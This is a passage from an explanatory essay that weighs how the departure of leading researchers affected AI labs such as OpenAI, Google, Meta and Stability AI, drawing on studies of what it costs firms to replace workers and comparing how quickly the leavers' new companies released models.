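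*Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), a German study of the unexpected deaths of 845 inventors, suggests why a researcher's departure may hurt the old employer less than it hurts collaborators. The inventors' collaborators became moderately less productive on average, but those who worked for the same employer did not. Collaborators at the same employer were also more likely to be promoted and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues argue that an employer with a gap to fill depends more on the people who already know the work, who can then ask for more resources and better conditions. OpenAI, which filled most of the founders' jobs from inside, had the same reason to treat its remaining experts well.

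### What it costs to replace a worker

The largest of these studies, *How Substitutable Are Workers?* (Jäger, Heining and Lazarus, 2024), is about ordinary employees. It compared about 34,000 small German firms in which a worker died unexpectedly with similar firms in which nobody died. In the first year, firms that had lost a worker employed on average 0.34 fewer people than the comparison firms. The gap fell to 0.12 in the second year and was too small to detect from the third year on.

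The firms filled the posts quickly, but they also raised the pay of the remaining workers, especially those in the same occupation, because these workers had become harder to do without. From these raises, Jäger and colleagues estimate that replacing a worker costs between 65% and 278% of a year's salary. In surveys, employers usually put the cost of hiring and training at about one month's pay. The cost per person also rises when a firm has to hire more people at once.

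If the range held for thirteen people earning $500,000 each (an invented salary), replacing them would have cost OpenAI between $4 million and $18 million. That is about the cost of GPT-3's final training run, and OpenAI could have paid it. The true figure might be much higher, because most workers in the study had done an apprenticeship rather than a degree, and the firms lost them one at a time. When a manager died, the pay of colleagues in other occupations tended to fall, which suggests they had been more productive with the manager there. That estimate is imprecise, but it is the most relevant to someone like Dario Amodei.

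### Google and the inventors of the Transformer

AI laboratories have also lost leading researchers, though never for reasons as unrelated to their work as a sudden death. Google's losses are the best known. In 2017 eight of its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the Transformer, the network design behind GPT-3 and almost every later language model. All eight had left by the summer of 2023. Aidan Gomez, who had been an intern, co-founded the AI company Cohere, and Łukasz Kaiser went to OpenAI. Noam Shazeer left in 2021 to start Character.AI, whose chatbot opened to the public about ten months later.

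Google's models kept improving. Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 after all eight had left, scored 84% on MMLU. That was 15 points above PaLM, which Shazeer had helped to build, but still two points below GPT-4. But Google's slowness had partly caused the departures. Shazeer had wanted Google to release a chatbot, and it had refused.

In August 2024 Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer and some of his colleagues. He then became one of the leaders of Gemini. The price included buying out Character.AI's investors, so it doesn't measure his value alone. Still, Google had thousands of AI researchers, and it is unlikely to have agreed to the deal if it thought any of them could do what he did.

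Google's loss of the Transformer's inventors is a poor guide to OpenAI's losses in 2021. The inventors left one or two at a time over six years, so colleagues could take over their work gradually, whereas most of the departures from OpenAI came within a few months. The inventors had also already published their design, but much of what Anthropic's founders knew was tacit.

### Meta and Mistral

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023. Two of the Llama paper's 14 authors, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, left soon afterwards and started the French company Mistral that April with Arthur Mensch of DeepMind, a co-author of the Chinchilla paper. Two more Llama authors soon joined them. In September, Mistral released Mistral 7B, which scored 60% on the MMLU benchmark, compared with 56% for a version of Meta's Llama 2 with almost twice as many parameters.

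The departures did not obviously hurt Meta at first. The largest model in the first Llama generation scored 63%, followed by 69% for Llama 2 in July 2023 and 87% for Llama 3.1 in July 2024, which was close to the best models of the time. But Llama 4 disappointed many users in April 2025, and Meta postponed its largest version. By then, only three of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper were still at the company.

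The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that these departures caused Llama's later trouble. Several of the 14, including Mistral's founders, had left before Meta trained Llama 3, which was a success. By then hundreds of people were working on Llama, and decisions by Meta's new managers are a likelier cause of the trouble. The early departures could have hurt Meta only by depriving it of people who would have been leading the work two years later. That is possible, and the doctoral students Waldinger studied suffered similar slow damage, but nobody has shown that it happened at Meta.

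Mistral's speed would have been much harder to match in 2021. Mistral 7B had one twenty-fifth as many parameters as GPT-3 and needed far fewer chips at once. By 2023, a new company could download other groups' models and study them. Meta had more people who knew how to train a large model than OpenAI did when Anthropic's founders left, so it could replace Lample and Lacroix more easily.

### OpenAI's later losses

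From 2024, OpenAI lost many of the people who had filled the gap left by Anthropic's founders. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike announced their resignations in May 2024, and John Schulman followed in August. On a single day in September, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph announced that they were leaving. Alec Radford left at the end of the year. Leike and Schulman joined Anthropic, though Schulman stayed for only about six months.

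OpenAI again promoted from inside, making Pachocki chief scientist in Sutskever's place. Two weeks before Murati resigned, the company had released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In December 2024 it announced o3, which scored 88% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 78% for o1. o3 came only three months after Murati resigned, which is too soon to test the new leaders. GPT-5, released in August 2025, is a better test of them. It was clearly stronger than anything OpenAI had offered when Murati left, although many users had expected more.

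OpenAI lost its clear lead over its rivals in this period, but this began with the release of Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, before most of the departures. Even after losing several of its most senior researchers within a year, OpenAI was still one of the leading laboratories in late 2026.

Safety research did worse, as interpretability had after 2021. Sutskever and Leike had led a team that studied how to control AI much more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Within days of the two leaders' resignations, it disbanded the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. OpenAI had others who could have led the team, so the decision is better evidence of its priorities than of a shortage of talent.

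Those who left did not quickly build models to rival OpenAI's. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had not released one by the end of 2025, though it had said from the start that it would sell nothing until it reached its final goal. Murati founded Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 with about 30 researchers and engineers, many of them from OpenAI, and by July she had raised $2 billion. Schulman became its chief scientist. The company's first large model, Inkling, came out in July 2026, 17 months after the company began. It had 975 billion parameters and was probably the best downloadable model from outside China, but it lagged behind Chinese ones. Thinking Machines had based Inkling's design on one Chinese model and used another to generate training data.

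Thinking Machines also lost Andrew Tulloch, who went to Meta in 2025, and Zoph and Luke Metz, who returned to OpenAI in January 2026. The company still finished Inkling six months later.

The departures of 2021 probably hurt OpenAI more than these did. By 2024 OpenAI had well over a thousand employees, so the people who joined Murati were a tiny part of its staff. In 2022, by one employee's estimate, it had only about 145 people working on research and policy, and thirteen people would have been 9% of them. By 2024 many more people had also worked on a large training run, at OpenAI and elsewhere.

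### Stability AI

Departures did coincide with a collapse in quality at Stability AI, the London company known for Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. In March 2024, Robin Rombach and two other creators of the original model resigned. That June the company released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, and users mocked it for drawing people with mangled limbs. Stability later admitted the release had fallen short of its standards. On 1 August, Rombach and several former colleagues launched Black Forest Labs with a model called FLUX.1, which many users preferred. Stability had made the leading free image model for almost two years, but lost that position within months of the resignations.

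The departures were not the only reason. Stability was also running out of money and struggling to pay for its computers, and its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, resigned in the same month as the researchers. They may have left because they saw the company failing. Even so, FLUX.1 shows that they took their skill with them, since it was better than the model Stability built at almost the same time.

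A core team left Stability together and went on making the same type of model, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI. But OpenAI in 2021 had a rich partner and a large group of experienced people to promote, and Stability had neither. Without them, OpenAI might have suffered similar damage.

### How soon the leavers caught up

| New company | Old employer | First notable model | Time from founding |
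|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | OpenAI | A 52-billion-parameter model, close to GPT-3 | 11 months or less |
| Character.AI | Google | A public chatbot | About 10 months |
| Mistral | Meta and DeepMind | Mistral 7B | 5 months |
| Black Forest Labs | Stability AI | FLUX.1 | About 5 months after the resignations |
| Thinking Machines | OpenAI | Inkling | 17 months |

The times depend at least as much on the size of the model as on the quality of the team. Mistral and Black Forest Labs were quickest, and their models were small enough for a start-up to train cheaply. Thinking Machines had famous researchers and $2 billion, but it was trying to catch up when the best models cost far more to train. GPT-3 was an easier target for Anthropic because it was already 18 months old when Anthropic described its own model, but in 2021 no one could download a model of that size to learn from.

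The table also leaves out companies that never produced a leading model. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar, two of the Transformer's inventors, founded Adept in 2022 with David Luan, who had helped OpenAI scale up its early language models. Vaswani and Parmar soon left to start another company, and in 2024 Amazon hired Luan and much of his team. Adept had experienced founders and hundreds of millions of dollars, so Anthropic's early success was not guaranteed, even for people who had built GPT-3.
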